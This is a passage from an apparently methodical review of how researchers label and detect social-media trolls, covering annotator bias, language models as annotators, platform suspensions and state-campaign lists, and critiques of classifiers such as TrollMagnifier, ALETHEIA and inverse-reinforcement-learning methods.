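Disagreement depends partly on how much of the account annotators see, which ranged from a single post in the study of bans to the whole profile in the hateful-user study. In the Gamergate trial runs, workers agreed less on batches of up to 20 tweets than on smaller ones, even though more context should help. The smaller batches did not necessarily produce better labels, because with 20 tweets to read, one worker may notice an insult that the others miss and be right to disagree. Ribeiro and colleagues leave the effect of extra context on label quality to future research.

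Annotators may also misread people who write differently from them. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used set of about 25,000 tweets labelled by crowdworkers. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely workers were to call it offensive (a correlation of 0.42). A classifier trained on these labels wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English typical of white users. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five such datasets.

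Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether the annotators were part of the cause. Workers who saw only the text said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone, compared with 33.1% among workers who were also told the tweet's likely dialect. So some of the "offensive" labels came from missing context, though the researchers acknowledge that some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

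Dialect is a bigger problem for judging accounts than for judging single tweets. Random mistakes mostly cancel out across 200 tweets. But someone who writes in a dialect does so repeatedly, and the resulting mistakes all push that person's score in the same direction.

Annotators' ratings also vary with their beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and fill in questionnaires about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), as did people with more conservative politics (−0.37). Conservative annotators were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Race made less difference to ratings of the anti-Black posts, which averaged 3.85 out of 5 among Black participants and 3.59 among white participants. A second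 study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, also found that people with higher scores for racist beliefs gave anti-Black posts lower ratings.

A study's labels therefore depend partly on whom it hires. The workers in the Gamergate study were 70% male and came from 56 countries, with many from the United States, Venezuela, Russia and Nigeria. They judged an English-language quarrel about sexism and video games, and some probably missed insults that an insider would have recognised.

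### Outvote the minority or keep its answer?

When annotators split three to two, most researchers keep the majority's answer and discard the other two. One argument for this is that much disagreement is error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) mentions lapses of attention and unclear guidelines, both of which researchers can fix. Good training and precise rules seem to reduce such errors. For *HateCheck* (2020), a set of short test cases for hate speech detectors, ten trained annotators reached a kappa of 0.93, and for *Hatemoji* (2021), a similar set with emoji, three experienced annotators reached 0.85. A platform also has to make one decision about each account, and a suspended user has good reason to complain if the decision depended on which moderator read the posts.

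These two figures overstate agreement, however. *HateCheck* used cases written to be clear and dropped 173 of the 3,901 after checking them. *Hatemoji* replaced 119 cases that were ambiguous or unrealistic, but a platform can't replace its ambiguous users. *Hatemoji* also uses Randolph's version of kappa, which assumes that annotators answering at random would choose each answer equally often. It would give A and B in the example 0.80 instead of 0.44.

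Other researchers think that a split vote often contains information. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) argues that settling subjective questions by majority can produce biased labels. For example, if only one of five annotators recognises an antisemitic code word such as "skypes", the other four will outvote that annotator.

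Annotators disagree partly because they believe different labels are right and partly because they express those beliefs inconsistently, a distinction made in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026). One way researchers can try to separate the two is to show people the same item twice, a check that *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends. An annotator who changes their answer is adding noise, while one who gives the same answer both times and still disagrees with everyone else probably has a different idea of what counts as hateful.

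Keeping every annotator's vote, rather than only the majority label, adds nothing to the cost of annotation and allows different thresholds for different purposes. A platform could send an account to a moderator if two of five annotators call it abusive, but suspend it only if all five do.

### Language models as annotators

On some tasks, language models now agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), people and models recorded how research papers describe their annotators. Two people gave the same answer 79.2% of the time, and the best model matched the final human answers 79.9% of the time. GPT-5.4 did less well on the linguistic task in *Exploring and Testing Skill-Based Behavioral Profile Annotation* (2026), where its kappa with two people averaged 0.60, compared with 0.78 between the two people.

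Language models do worst on labels that require interpretation. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) tested four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and a version of GPT-5.6, on conversations with a chatbot designed to help people reflect. All four recognised when the chatbot restated what someone had said, with a kappa of at least 0.85. For the category "insight", kappa ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. For "challenge", three of the models scored below 0.40 while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.85, so the choice of model can matter a lot. Deciding whether someone is sincere or trying to provoke people is probably more like these harder categories.

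The direction of a model's errors matters as well as their number. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a model matched 86.4% of human labels on 7,838 texts, but it labelled 748 harmless texts hateful and only 270 hateful texts harmless. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small, older models on tweets and found that Zephyr missed 73% of offensive tweets, while Mistral labelled 60% of non-hateful tweets as hate speech. Changing the instructions did not reliably fix either problem.

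A model can even get the total exactly right by accident. In Kotte's sample, 43.0% of tweets were hateful, and Zephyr's estimate was also 43.0%. But Zephyr missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. These errors cancelled out, so checking only the total would not have revealed them.

A model that makes more errors on one group than another can make the two look different when they are not. Suppose that 5% of users in both groups are trolls, and the model catches 80% of them in each. It mislabels 2% of normal users in group B but 6% in group A, whose members write in a dialect it handles badly. The model will label 9.7% of group A as trolls, compared with 5.9% of group B, even though it is more than 90% accurate in both. A larger sample would only make the researcher more confident of the false result. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026)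 warns that such errors can exaggerate or even reverse a relationship. Language models may well handle some dialects worse than others. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score text as a stand-in for human judges, matched human preferences less often on African American Language than on mainstream white English.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this kind of problem changes a study's conclusion. They had 18 language models produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the models' labels and again with human ones. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, usually by missing a real difference. Those models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer errors, but better accuracy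 only partly reduced the risk. Results close to the threshold of statistical significance were the least reliable.

The usual remedy is to have people label a small random sample, measure how the model's labels differ from theirs, and adjust the final estimate. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) suggests also keeping the model's probability for each label, since "51% troll" and "99% troll" would otherwise count the same. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections reduced false positives to the expected level but increased the share of real effects that researchers missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no model kept false positives to around 10%. Because these corrections assume the human labels are correct, they can't remove a bias that the annotators share.

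### Did Twitter suspend the accounts that annotators called abusive?

If annotators and platforms recognise the same trolls, the accounts that annotators call abusive should be the ones that platforms later suspend. Two of the Twitter studies allow a comparison. Chatzakou and colleagues checked for suspensions in February 2017, about half a year after collecting the tweets, and Ribeiro and colleagues did so in January 2018, about three months after collection. The group sizes for the Gamergate study come from its longer version, *Detecting Cyberbullying and Cyberaggression in Social Media* (2019).

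| Annotators' label | Accounts | Suspended | Share suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bully (Gamergate study) | 58 | 0 | 0% |
| Aggressor (Gamergate study) | 43 | 8 | 18.6% |
| Normal (Gamergate study) | 787 | 64 | 8.1% |
| Hateful (hateful-user study) | 544 | 96 | 17.6% |
| Normal (hateful-user study) | 4,427 | 40 | 0.9% |

In the hateful-user study, Twitter was about 20 times as likely to suspend a hateful account as a normal one, which is some evidence that the annotators had found a real difference. But Twitter did not suspend 448 of the 544 hateful accounts. If we treat "hateful" and "suspended" as labels from two annotators, their raw agreement is 90%, the same as in the invented example, and their kappa is 0.25.

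In the Gamergate study, the workers had labeled 64 of the 72 suspended accounts normal. If bullies and aggressors both count as abusive, the kappa between the workers' labels and Twitter's suspensions is very close to zero.

The difference between the two studies may have more to do with spam than with abuse. Ribeiro and colleagues report that most Twitter suspensions were for spam. They found their accounts by following retweets, and people rarely retweet spammers, so few spammers would have entered their sample. The Gamergate researchers collected tweets by hashtag, which spammers often use, and their workers may have mistaken some spammers for normal users. The 8.1% is therefore weak evidence that the workers overlooked abusive people.

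The missing suspensions also don't show that the workers were wrong about the bullies. Of the 58 bullies, 22 had deleted their accounts by February 2017, so Twitter could no longer suspend them. Chatzakou and colleagues suggest that they may have done so to avoid suspension, but people who had been harassed and hit back might also have left. According to *Detecting Cyberbullying and Cyberaggression in Social Media* (2019), a longer version of the same study, Twitter had suspended most of the bullies by September 2018, and only about 5% were still active. A researcher who used suspensions as ground truth would have labeled all of these bullies normal in 2017 and most of them abusive in 2018.

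A platform's rules can also change. Twitter began enforcing stricter rules on hateful conduct on 18 December 2017. In the hateful-user study, Twitter had suspended 55 of the accounts that annotators labelled hateful and 14 of those they labelled normal by 12 December, and 96 and 40 by mid-January. Suspensions of normal accounts grew proportionally faster, so the new rules did not simply bring Twitter's decisions closer to the annotators'.

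A platform may also barely enforce its rules. After five months, Twitter had suspended only 8.4% of the people who posted hateful tweets in the representative sample from 2022. They were no more likely to be suspended than other users once the researchers controlled for other differences. Twitter removed scams far more reliably, so an account that survives for months may still belong to someone who harasses people but doesn't run scams.

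Classifiers can learn either label well. Ribeiro and colleagues trained GraphSAGE on Twitter's suspensions and got an AUC of 93%, nearly as high as with the annotators' labels, even though the two sets of labels overlapped little.

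## Accounts that platforms attribute to state campaigns

Platforms rarely explain why they suspend an account, but they have sometimes announced that a group of accounts belonged to a state's influence campaign. Researchers who study such campaigns usually treat these announcements as ground truth, so they define a troll as an account that a platform or government has named, regardless of what it posted. For example, one of the Russian accounts that Reddit named had shared an amusing picture of a dog, probably to look like an ordinary user.

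### How investigators make the lists

A platform can see data that its users cannot, such as the devices and IP addresses from which people log in and the phone numbers they register. If 40 accounts supposedly belong to people in 40 American towns but all log in from one office building in St Petersburg, that is strong evidence about who runs them, even if every post looks sincere. Governments can add intelligence, and journalists can add leaked documents or interviews with former employees.

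Much of the work of linking accounts to state campaigns is manual. In *SoK*, Xiao and Mayer (2023) reviewed 248 papers on detecting misinformation, including about 40 that classify accounts. They point out that the studies of troll and bot accounts all relied on published lists but omitted how much human investigation the lists had required. People compiled one list of several hundred Twitter accounts with possible links to the Internet Research Agency by examining the accounts and their tweets by hand and drawing on unpublished outside intelligence. Two longer lists from the US government also relied on non-public information.

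Twitter published its first archive in October 2018, with more than 10 million tweets from 3,841 accounts that it attributed to the Internet Research Agency and 770 that it linked to Iran. It later added campaigns from other countries, including China, Venezuela and the United Arab Emirates. Reddit named 944 accounts in April 2018, but only 335 of them had posted anything. It left their profile pages online so that researchers could study them.

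Saeed, Ali and colleagues (2021) point out in *TROLLMAGNIFIER* that neither company disclosed how it had identified the accounts. Outsiders can read the posts but not the login records. In 2019, Twitter removed 228 accounts from the Russian archive after deciding that they belonged to a Venezuelan operation. A researcher could hardly have discovered this mistake from the tweets, and a classifier trained on the original archive would have learned from the mislabelled accounts.

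Omissions are even harder to notice. If investigators found the accounts through shared IP addresses, the list will mostly contain accounts whose operators were careless about hiding those addresses. Accounts run by more careful operators may be among a study's control accounts.

### What researchers can still obtain

X, called Twitter until 2023, has an archive that covers campaigns from 2018 to 2022. *ALETHEIA*, the December 2025 study that combines network features with text, still had to use it. Other companies, including Meta and TikTok, have published reports that count and describe the networks they remove, but a classifier needs the accounts' posts and connections. Researchers in 2026 therefore work mostly with old campaigns, or with lists from other sources, such as the 70 accounts that a South Korean state institute named in 2024.

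Control accounts have become scarce too. In 2023, the company ended the free access that researchers had used to collect ordinary users' tweets. Xiao and Mayer looked for the data and code behind 50 papers, 36 of which had analysed tweets, and found complete materials for only 14. When they wrote to researchers about 27 papers, nine replied, and six of those supplied code or part of the data.

The EU's Digital Services Act has reopened some access by requiring very large platforms to let qualified researchers use public data. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request non-public data. Enforcement has been slow. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The research must also concern risks within the EU, and a platform can object that a request would endanger its security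 or expose confidential information. A platform could easily object in this way to a request for the evidence behind an attribution, since publishing that evidence would show operators how they were caught. The new rules may therefore help researchers more in collecting control accounts than in obtaining lists of trolls.

### Country labels on X

In November 2025, X began to display the country or region where it believes each account is based. It infers this from IP addresses, so outsiders can now see a small part of the evidence that was previously internal. According to Axios (2025), the labels suggested that several accounts claiming to belong to Trump-supporting women were run from Thailand.

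Other location labels were wrong. Michigan Public (2025) reported that labels placed three NBC journalists in countries or regions they had only recently visited. A Canadian account appeared to be in the United States because its posting software used an American server, according to Lethbridge News Now. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed some errors on an outdated method of estimating locations, as Social Media Today reported, and promised that accuracy would soon be "nearly 99.99%".

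Even an accurate location label would show only where somebody logs in. Fortune (2025) noted that no evidence linked the newly exposed accounts to foreign states. A person in Thailand who poses as an American patriot may work for a government, or may want to attract followers and sell them something.

Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, provide the best evidence on such accounts. They collected 8,200 accounts whose profiles claimed a US location and showed an interest in US politics. X's location labels placed half of them outside the country, most often in Nigeria, Canada or the United Kingdom. Before the labels appeared, these accounts had posted more scams, cryptocurrency promotion and misleading content than the other half, but less toxic content, and they leaned no further left or right. A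 classifier trained to find such mismatches would probably learn to recognise scammers.

Some of the owners may have moved abroad. Others have good reasons to hide where they are, and Human Rights Watch warned in *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) that the feature could help governments pursue critics in other countries. A careful state operator can also use a VPN, a service that hides a user's real location, although X marks some accounts that appear to use one. The label is a reasonable starting point for an investigation, but it is weak evidence of foreign origin and no evidence of state control.

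### Looking for accounts that resemble known trolls

Saeed and colleagues built TrollMagnifier to find Russian accounts that Reddit had missed. They reasoned that people who run trolls by hand do not post in lockstep as simple bots do, but still help each other, for example by commenting in each other's threads to keep a discussion going. The system works in four steps:

1. Take the 335 active accounts that Reddit named as a seed list.
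2. Collect everyone who commented in a thread that a known troll started, or who opened a thread with the same title as one of theirs. This gave 53,763 accounts.
3. Train a classifier on the 335 known trolls and 335 random accounts from this pool.
4. Run the classifier on the whole pool.

Many innocent people enter the pool in step 2. When someone shares a link on Reddit, the site suggests the title of the web page, so two strangers who share the same news article usually open threads with the same title. It was sensible to take the control accounts from the pool, because if the controls had been random Reddit users, the classifier could have succeeded by flagging anyone who had ever come across a known troll.

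Three of the nine features describe the account by itself: how many comments it has written, how many threads it has opened, and how old it is. The other six measure its contact with the seed list:

- the share of its threads that have the same title as a known troll's thread
- the share of its comments in threads where a known troll also commented
- the share of its comments in threads that a known troll started
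- the share of its comments that reply directly to a known troll's opening post
- the share of its comments that reply to a known troll's comment
- the share of its comments that reply to a known troll's comment in a known troll's thread

In cross-validation, a random forest did best of four methods, with an F1 of 97.8%. It then flagged 1,248 accounts in the pool, nearly four times as many as the 335 on the seed list.

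Most of the 1,248 detections could be false positives. The random forest misclassified 2.2% of the accounts in cross-validation. If it wrongly flagged ordinary accounts at the same rate, it would flag about 1,180 accounts in a pool of this size that contained no trolls. The value of the detections therefore depends on how well the researchers could confirm them.

### Checking the 1,248 accounts

Saeed and colleagues looked for four signs that an account was a troll.

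| Sign | Accounts | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Account suspended or deleted | 298 | Suspended for spam, or the owner left Reddit |
| At least one post or comment deleted | 304 | The owner regretted it |
| Created on the same day as a known troll | 66 | Coincidence |
| Used one of the known trolls' ten most typical words | 359 | The words include "people", "money" and "news" |

Altogether, 824 accounts showed at least one sign, so the paper claims that 66% of the detected accounts "show signs of being controlled by malicious actors". The vocabulary test is too weak to support this claim. Without it, the share would be at most 54%, and lower if any accounts showed more than one of the other signs. The researchers also do not say how often the undetected accounts in the pool showed the same signs. If a quarter of those had also disappeared by 2021, the 298 missing accounts would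 not be evidence of malicious control.

Two further tests included a comparison with undetected accounts. Daily variation in the number of threads opened by detected accounts had a correlation of 0.5 with that of known trolls, compared with 0.07 for undetected accounts. For comments, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.33. But the classifier had selected accounts partly for commenting in the same threads as known trolls, and people who comment in the same threads tend to do so at about the same time. The 424 detected accounts that showed none of the four signs matched the known trolls' timing about as closely as the whole group did. Saeed and colleagues take this as evidence that those accounts were trolls too, but it could also mean that the four signs are poor at distinguishing trolls from other users.

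In the other test, the detected accounts used typical troll words in contexts more like those of the known trolls. The difference was statistically significant for only three of the ten words.

To estimate how many trolls the system had missed, two of the researchers read 20 undetected accounts and judged up to two of them to be trolls. They call this a false negative rate of 10%, but it is the share of undetected accounts that looked like trolls. If the same share held across the whole pool, the system would have missed about 5,250 trolls, four times as many as it caught. The true number may be far lower, because the sample was tiny and the researchers were looking for inflammatory, insincere or off-topic messages, which many people who don't work for Russia also post.

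### Is success guaranteed?

Xiao and Mayer object that detectors of this kind have "tautological" targets. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has a clear definition of a troll account that can be applied from the outside. Some trolls are automated and many are not, and they may post political falsehoods, advertisements or anything in between.
2. In practice, then, a troll is an account that behaves like known trolls, for example by appearing in the same threads.
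3. The features measure this same behaviour.
4. The classifier will therefore succeed at finding accounts that behave like known trolls, because that is all that "troll" means here.
5. It cannot find trolls that behave in a new way.

The second premise is true of the 1,248 new accounts but not of the original 335. Reddit identified the original accounts after its own investigation, and they could have turned out to have no public interaction with each other, in which case the classifier would have failed. Its F1 of 97.8% is therefore a real finding about this campaign, provided that the researchers computed the features fairly. But nobody has investigated who runs the new accounts, and the main reason for calling them trolls is that they resemble the accounts on the seed list.

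In one thread about Turkey, a detected account brought up an incident to shame the Turkish military, a known troll added that Turks could not be trusted, and a third user accused the troll of racism. Saeed and colleagues interpret this as a quarrel staged by trolls working together, but the detected account could equally belong to a real person whose remark the troll exploited. They themselves describe a stage of such campaigns in which unwitting users join in, and those users would also have high values for the features used to detect trolls.

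The fifth step is hard to dispute, and Saeed and colleagues accept that their system cannot detect campaigns unlike those it was trained on. Operators could evade detection by never letting their accounts interact with each other. The researchers reply that this would make a campaign less effective, since staged arguments are a large part of the work. That may have been true of the Russian accounts, but the researchers found only 49 cases in which one known troll replied to another's comment.

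### One feature does nearly all the work

Xiao and Mayer also repeated the experiment, using code and prepared data from Saeed and colleagues, and got the published results. The data contained six features, all totals or shares. It had no timestamps or account names, so Xiao and Mayer could not study coordination over time, draw the network, or inspect the detected accounts to see whether they seemed like trolls.

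Xiao and Mayer then varied one feature at a time to see how the classifier responded. Only one feature, comments in threads where known trolls had also commented, consistently gave an accuracy above 60%. Most of the others did no better than chance. This kind of analysis can overlook features that help only in combination, but it suggests that an apparently elaborate system relied mostly on one feature. Xiao and Mayer conclude that a person might do the job as well or better.

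Measuring the share of an account's comments made in threads with known trolls also favours accounts that comment little, because everyone in the pool has had some contact with a known troll's posts. One such comment makes up 50% of the total for someone who has written two, but only 0.3% for someone who has written 300. The detected accounts had written about 22 comments each, nearly the same as the known trolls' average of 21, while random users of the same forums had written 300. Many of the detected accounts may therefore belong to people who tried Reddit briefly and happened to encounter a troll.

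The decisive feature may also leak the label. Every thread in which a known troll comments contains at least one known troll's comment, its own. Unless the researchers excluded an account's own comments, all 335 trolls would score 100% on this feature, and the classifier could rely almost entirely on it. Saeed and colleagues do not mention such an exclusion when they describe the feature. In an earlier comparison, they counted only threads that trolls shared with *other* trolls, and the difference from random users was small. A single cut-off on that measure would have classified at most 57% of a balanced sample correctly. This does not prove a leak, but anyone reusing the method should check for one.

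### The case for finding more of the same

The best reply to the circularity argument is that more accounts from a known campaign are worth finding. A moderator who has identified 335 trolls would still want to find another, even if it behaves exactly like the others. For example, Saeed and colleagues retrained the system on 28 accounts that a journalist had attributed to the United Arab Emirates, and it flagged 13 more from a pool of 43,183, few enough for a person to check in an afternoon.

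Independent evidence can also remove this circularity. If Reddit later suspended a detected account for belonging to the same campaign, that would confirm the prediction, since Reddit can consult login records that the classifier never used. The 298 missing accounts do not provide this confirmation, because the researchers combined suspensions with voluntary deletions and did not know why any account was suspended. They sent their results to Reddit but had not received a response when they published. A fairer test would train a classifier on the first accounts a platform names, then count how many of the accounts named later the classifier had already found. Classifiers can also rely less on contact with the seed list, as those trained on sequences of actions do.

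### When the researcher writes the rules

In Portugal, there was no list of trolls to start from. Lacerda (2020), in *TrollBus, An Empirical Study Of Features For Troll Detection*, a master's dissertation at the University of Porto, therefore labelled Portuguese Twitter accounts by nine rules. An account was suspicious if it:

- talked only about politics
- insulted people
- shared fake news
- followed many more accounts than followed it
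- dated from around the time of the elections
- had many digits in its username
- had a profile name that was not a normal personal name
- had no face in its profile picture
- never mentioned private life or linked to other social media

An account that met at least five of the rules counted as a troll. A program first scored accounts on six criteria, and to save time Lacerda examined only those that scored at least four.

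Xiao and Mayer's argument applies fully here. Two of the classifier's features, whether the picture contains a face and whether the name is normal, came directly from the scoring program. Others, such as the account's age, closely follow the rules. The most important feature was political insults, but insulting people was already one of the rules. The result therefore partly reflects Lacerda's definition and cannot show independently that Portuguese trolls are especially rude.

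The rules can also separate people who behave alike. Lacerda did not label one user a troll because he used a normal name, showed his face and posted about his life, even though he often insulted others, followed far more accounts than followed him and had joined only months earlier. A shy person with the same opinions and a flag as a profile picture could have been labelled a troll. Lacerda preferred not to label doubtful cases as trolls, which is reasonable if the aim is to avoid false accusations. But these users then become examples of normal behaviour, and the classifier learns to treat abusive accounts as normal if they show a face.

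### Adding a graph

*ALETHEIA* uses the same Reddit seed list as TrollMagnifier but represents the accounts as a network. It links two accounts if one replied to the other or later opened a thread with the same title. For each account, it computes six simple measures, such as the number of links in each direction and the average number of links its neighbours have. It can also add a numerical summary of the user's latest 100 posts. GraphSAGE combines this information across neighbours, and a random forest then classifies each account.

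| Information used | F1 on Reddit |
|---|---|
| TrollMagnifier's features | 92.7% |
| Text only | 58.6% |
| Connections only | 94.4% |
| Connections and text, best version | 96.4% |

Text alone was barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.51, but adding it to connections improved the result slightly. The scores seem to be averages over trolls and ordinary users. Since almost all of the 46,000 accounts in the network were ordinary, the best version's average recall of 93.7% probably means that it caught about 87% of the trolls. This is still a good result, because the ordinary users were hard to tell apart from the trolls: all of them had been in contact with the trolls or shared the same links.

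On five campaigns from X's archive, the system used connections alone and reached F1 scores between 95.5% and 99.6%. These scores are probably misleading. The archive contains tweets by trolls but none by ordinary users, who appear only because a troll replied to, mentioned or retweeted them. Every recorded action in the resulting network therefore starts with a troll. A classifier could succeed by flagging every account that had taken any action, which it could identify from the number of links in each direction. On the real platform, ordinary users reply and retweet too, so this method would not separate them from trolls.

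The researchers added artificial links to ordinary users, and the classifier still worked. This is somewhat reassuring, but artificial links may not resemble what people actually do. Only a test with ordinary users' full activity could show whether the result holds for real behavior, and X no longer makes that activity easy to collect.

A second part of the system predicts whom trolls will contact next, with an average AUC of 96.6%. A platform could use it to warn likely targets. Its inputs include a label for each account as troll or ordinary, so it can only help once somebody has identified the trolls.

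### Suspected trolls in South Korea

The Korean study of June 2026, *Cross-National Information Attacks*, began with 70 accounts on Naver News. The Institute for National Security Strategy, a state research institute, had named them for persistently promoting the interests of a foreign country, which the paper calls only a "major neighboring state". The researchers collected 112 million comments, written between 2006 and 2025 by about 4 million users. These users followed the 70 accounts, were followed by them, or had commented on the same articles.

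With so few confirmed trolls, the study needed a definition of "suspected" ones. A comment counted as suspected troll content if its author appeared to be from the neighbouring state, it expressed moral condemnation or praise, and it either condemned South Korea or the neighbouring state's rivals or praised that state or its partners. The signs of origin were unusual language and a region marker based on the IP address. Three researchers agreed almost perfectly on foreign origin (0.994), which the region marker usually settled, but only moderately on moral emotion (0.51).

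A person can meet these conditions without working for a government. A student from the neighbouring state could meet all three, and so could a Korean who lives there and is angry at politicians in Seoul. The researchers labelled one comment as condemning Korea and praising the neighbouring state, and the person who wrote it claimed to belong to an ethnic minority of that state and to live in Japan. That claim may have been false, but there are people who fit that description.

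To judge whole accounts, the researchers also needed confirmed non-trolls. They read 20 comments from each of 100 random users and kept the 81 users whom all three readers considered innocent. They then trained classifiers on 151 accounts, using 24 features. Fourteen came from the comment classifier, and the other ten covered behaviour and connections, such as repeated comments and links to the known trolls. The best classifier reached an F1 of 0.94. Leaving out the 19 doubtful users made the task easier. The readers had also used the same three conditions that the comment classifier had learned, so this evaluation is circular too.

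The classifier flagged 23,998 of the 4 million users, or 0.59%, after the researchers removed accounts without a single troll comment. The test set had only 81 non-trolls, too few to show that the false alarm rate was below 0.59%. Even if the classifier made no errors on those 81, its false alarm rate could still be more than 3%.

The researchers supported the detections in three ways. First, the flagged accounts' activity followed that of the known trolls more closely than other users' activity did, with daily correlations of 0.81 and 0.65. This is useful evidence because the classifier did not use posting time as a feature. However, people who live in the same country or care about the same news will also be active at similar times.

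Second, the comment classifier marked an average of 67% of a flagged user's comments as troll content, compared with 22% for other users. But these scores had helped to select the flagged users. The 22% is also a concern, because it means that either millions of ordinary commenters regularly write like foreign trolls or the comment classifier raises many false alarms.

Third, flagged accounts used more words typical of the neighbouring state. The researchers counted these words only in passages that the comment classifier had already marked as foreign, so this test was not independent either. Such words may also reflect where a user comes from without indicating who pays them.

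New suspected trolls also arrived more often around elections, at 34 a week compared with 23 at other times. Elections attracted other users as well, so the suspected trolls' share of new users rose only from 0.82% to 0.91%. The increase could come from campaigns, which target elections, or from people with strong political opinions, who are also drawn to them.

The researchers acknowledge that the flagged accounts are predictions, not "independently verified state actors". They masked the usernames in their public data and sent the list to Naver and the institute. Naver could compare the flagged accounts' logins with those of the original 70, which would be better evidence of who runs the flagged accounts than any of the three tests.

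## Recognising trolls by the order of their actions

Detectors such as TrollMagnifier depend on an account's contact with known trolls. Another line of research looks at what an account does after something happens to it, and largely ignores whom it meets and what it writes. Suppose two people each open a thread on Reddit, and a stranger tells both that they are wrong. One writes back, while the other opens a new thread somewhere else. A single choice like this means little, but dozens may set an account apart even if its posts look unremarkable.

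### States, actions and policies

A state is the situation an account is in, an action is what it does next, and a policy is the set of probabilities with which it takes each action in each state. For *Beyond Content*, Schneider and colleagues borrowed their states and actions from Yuan, Schneider and Rizoiu (2025), in *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who had devised them to compare ordinary Reddit users. The state depends on the latest event, and there are 12 possibilities:

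- The account has just opened a thread (one state).
- It has just commented directly on an opening post, either in a thread that is new to it or in one it had already joined (two states).
- It has just replied to a comment, again in a new or familiar thread, and the reply agreed, disagreed or was neutral (six states).
- It has just received a reply that agreed, disagreed or was neutral (three states).

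The six actions are waiting for a reply, opening a thread, commenting on an opening post, and replying to a comment with agreement, neutrality or disagreement. The method needs some text, because a language model has to classify the stance of each reply. The model Yuan and colleagues trained for this was right only 68% of the time.

The simplest way to estimate a policy is to count:

π(a | s) = times the account took action a in state s / times the account was in state s

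The result is called the empirical policy. This invented history has ten steps.

| Step | State | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened a thread | Opens a thread |
| 2 | Opened a thread | Opens a thread |
| 3 | Opened a thread | Waits |
| 4 | Received a disagreeing reply | Opens a thread |
| 5 | Opened a thread | Comments on an opening post |
| 6 | Commented in a new thread | Opens a thread |
| 7 | Opened a thread | Opens a thread |
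| 8 | Opened a thread | Waits |
| 9 | Received a disagreeing reply | Replies, disagreeing |
| 10 | Replied, disagreeing, in a familiar thread | Opens a thread |

The account was in the state "opened a thread" six times and three of those times it opened another, so the probability of that transition is 3/6, or 0.50. The other probabilities follow the same way.

| State | Wait | Open thread | Comment | Reply, agreeing | Reply, neutral | Reply, disagreeing |
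|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a thread | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Received a disagreeing reply | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Commented in a new thread | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replied, disagreeing, in a familiar thread | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full table has a row for each of the 12 states. This account never reached eight of them, so those rows hold only a default value such as zero. Joining the 12 rows of six numbers end to end gives the account's 72 features. A random forest or another standard classifier then learns from these features.

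The last two rows show a weakness of estimating probabilities by counting. The account was in each of these states only once, yet the table gives a probability of 1, just as it would after a hundred identical choices.

### Guessing what an account would do

Schneider and colleagues also tried two methods that fill in the missing rows. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes the user seeks rewards and searches for rewards that would explain the user's behaviour. The program starts with an arbitrary reward for each state and works out how an imaginary user seeking those rewards would act. It then compares how often the imaginary user and the real one reach each state, adjusts the rewards to bring those frequencies closer, and repeats. Many sets of rewards can explain the same behaviour, so the version used here favours policies that are as random as the observations allow. The final rewards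 imply a probability for every action in every state, including states the account never reached.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) learns a policy from the user's choices without estimating rewards. One neural network learns to imitate those choices while a second learns to distinguish the imitations from the real ones. Training continues until the second network does no better than chance, and the first network's policy then provides the 72 numbers.

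A "reward" here is only a number that makes the observed actions likely, so an employee with a quota of posts and someone who loves posting could have the same rewards.

### Trolls who ignore their audience

Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara (2020) were the first to detect trolls with inverse reinforcement learning, in *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They studied 342 Twitter accounts from the US Congress list of Russian trolls and 1,981 users who had tweeted about the 2016 election. An account was in one of three states, depending on whether other users had just retweeted it, had replied to or mentioned it, or had not reacted. In each state, it could tweet, retweet, reply or do nothing. They used the estimated reward for each of the 12 combinations of state and action as a feature.

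The best classifier had an AUC of 89.1%. It caught 79.5% of the trolls but also flagged about one in six ordinary users.

Luceri and colleagues first tried to group the accounts by their actions alone, leaving out other people's reactions. In four of the five groups, trolls made up 14% to 17% of the accounts, so the grouping hardly separated them from other users. In the fifth group, whose members replied unusually often, only 5% were trolls.

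The estimated rewards differed more clearly. Trolls had higher average rewards for writing original tweets, whatever had just happened to them, while ordinary users had higher average rewards for being retweeted. Luceri and colleagues concluded that trolls post their material regardless of feedback. *Five Myths About Influence Operations*, which draws on 25 million tweets from seven state campaigns, also lists as a myth the belief that such operations learn from feedback.

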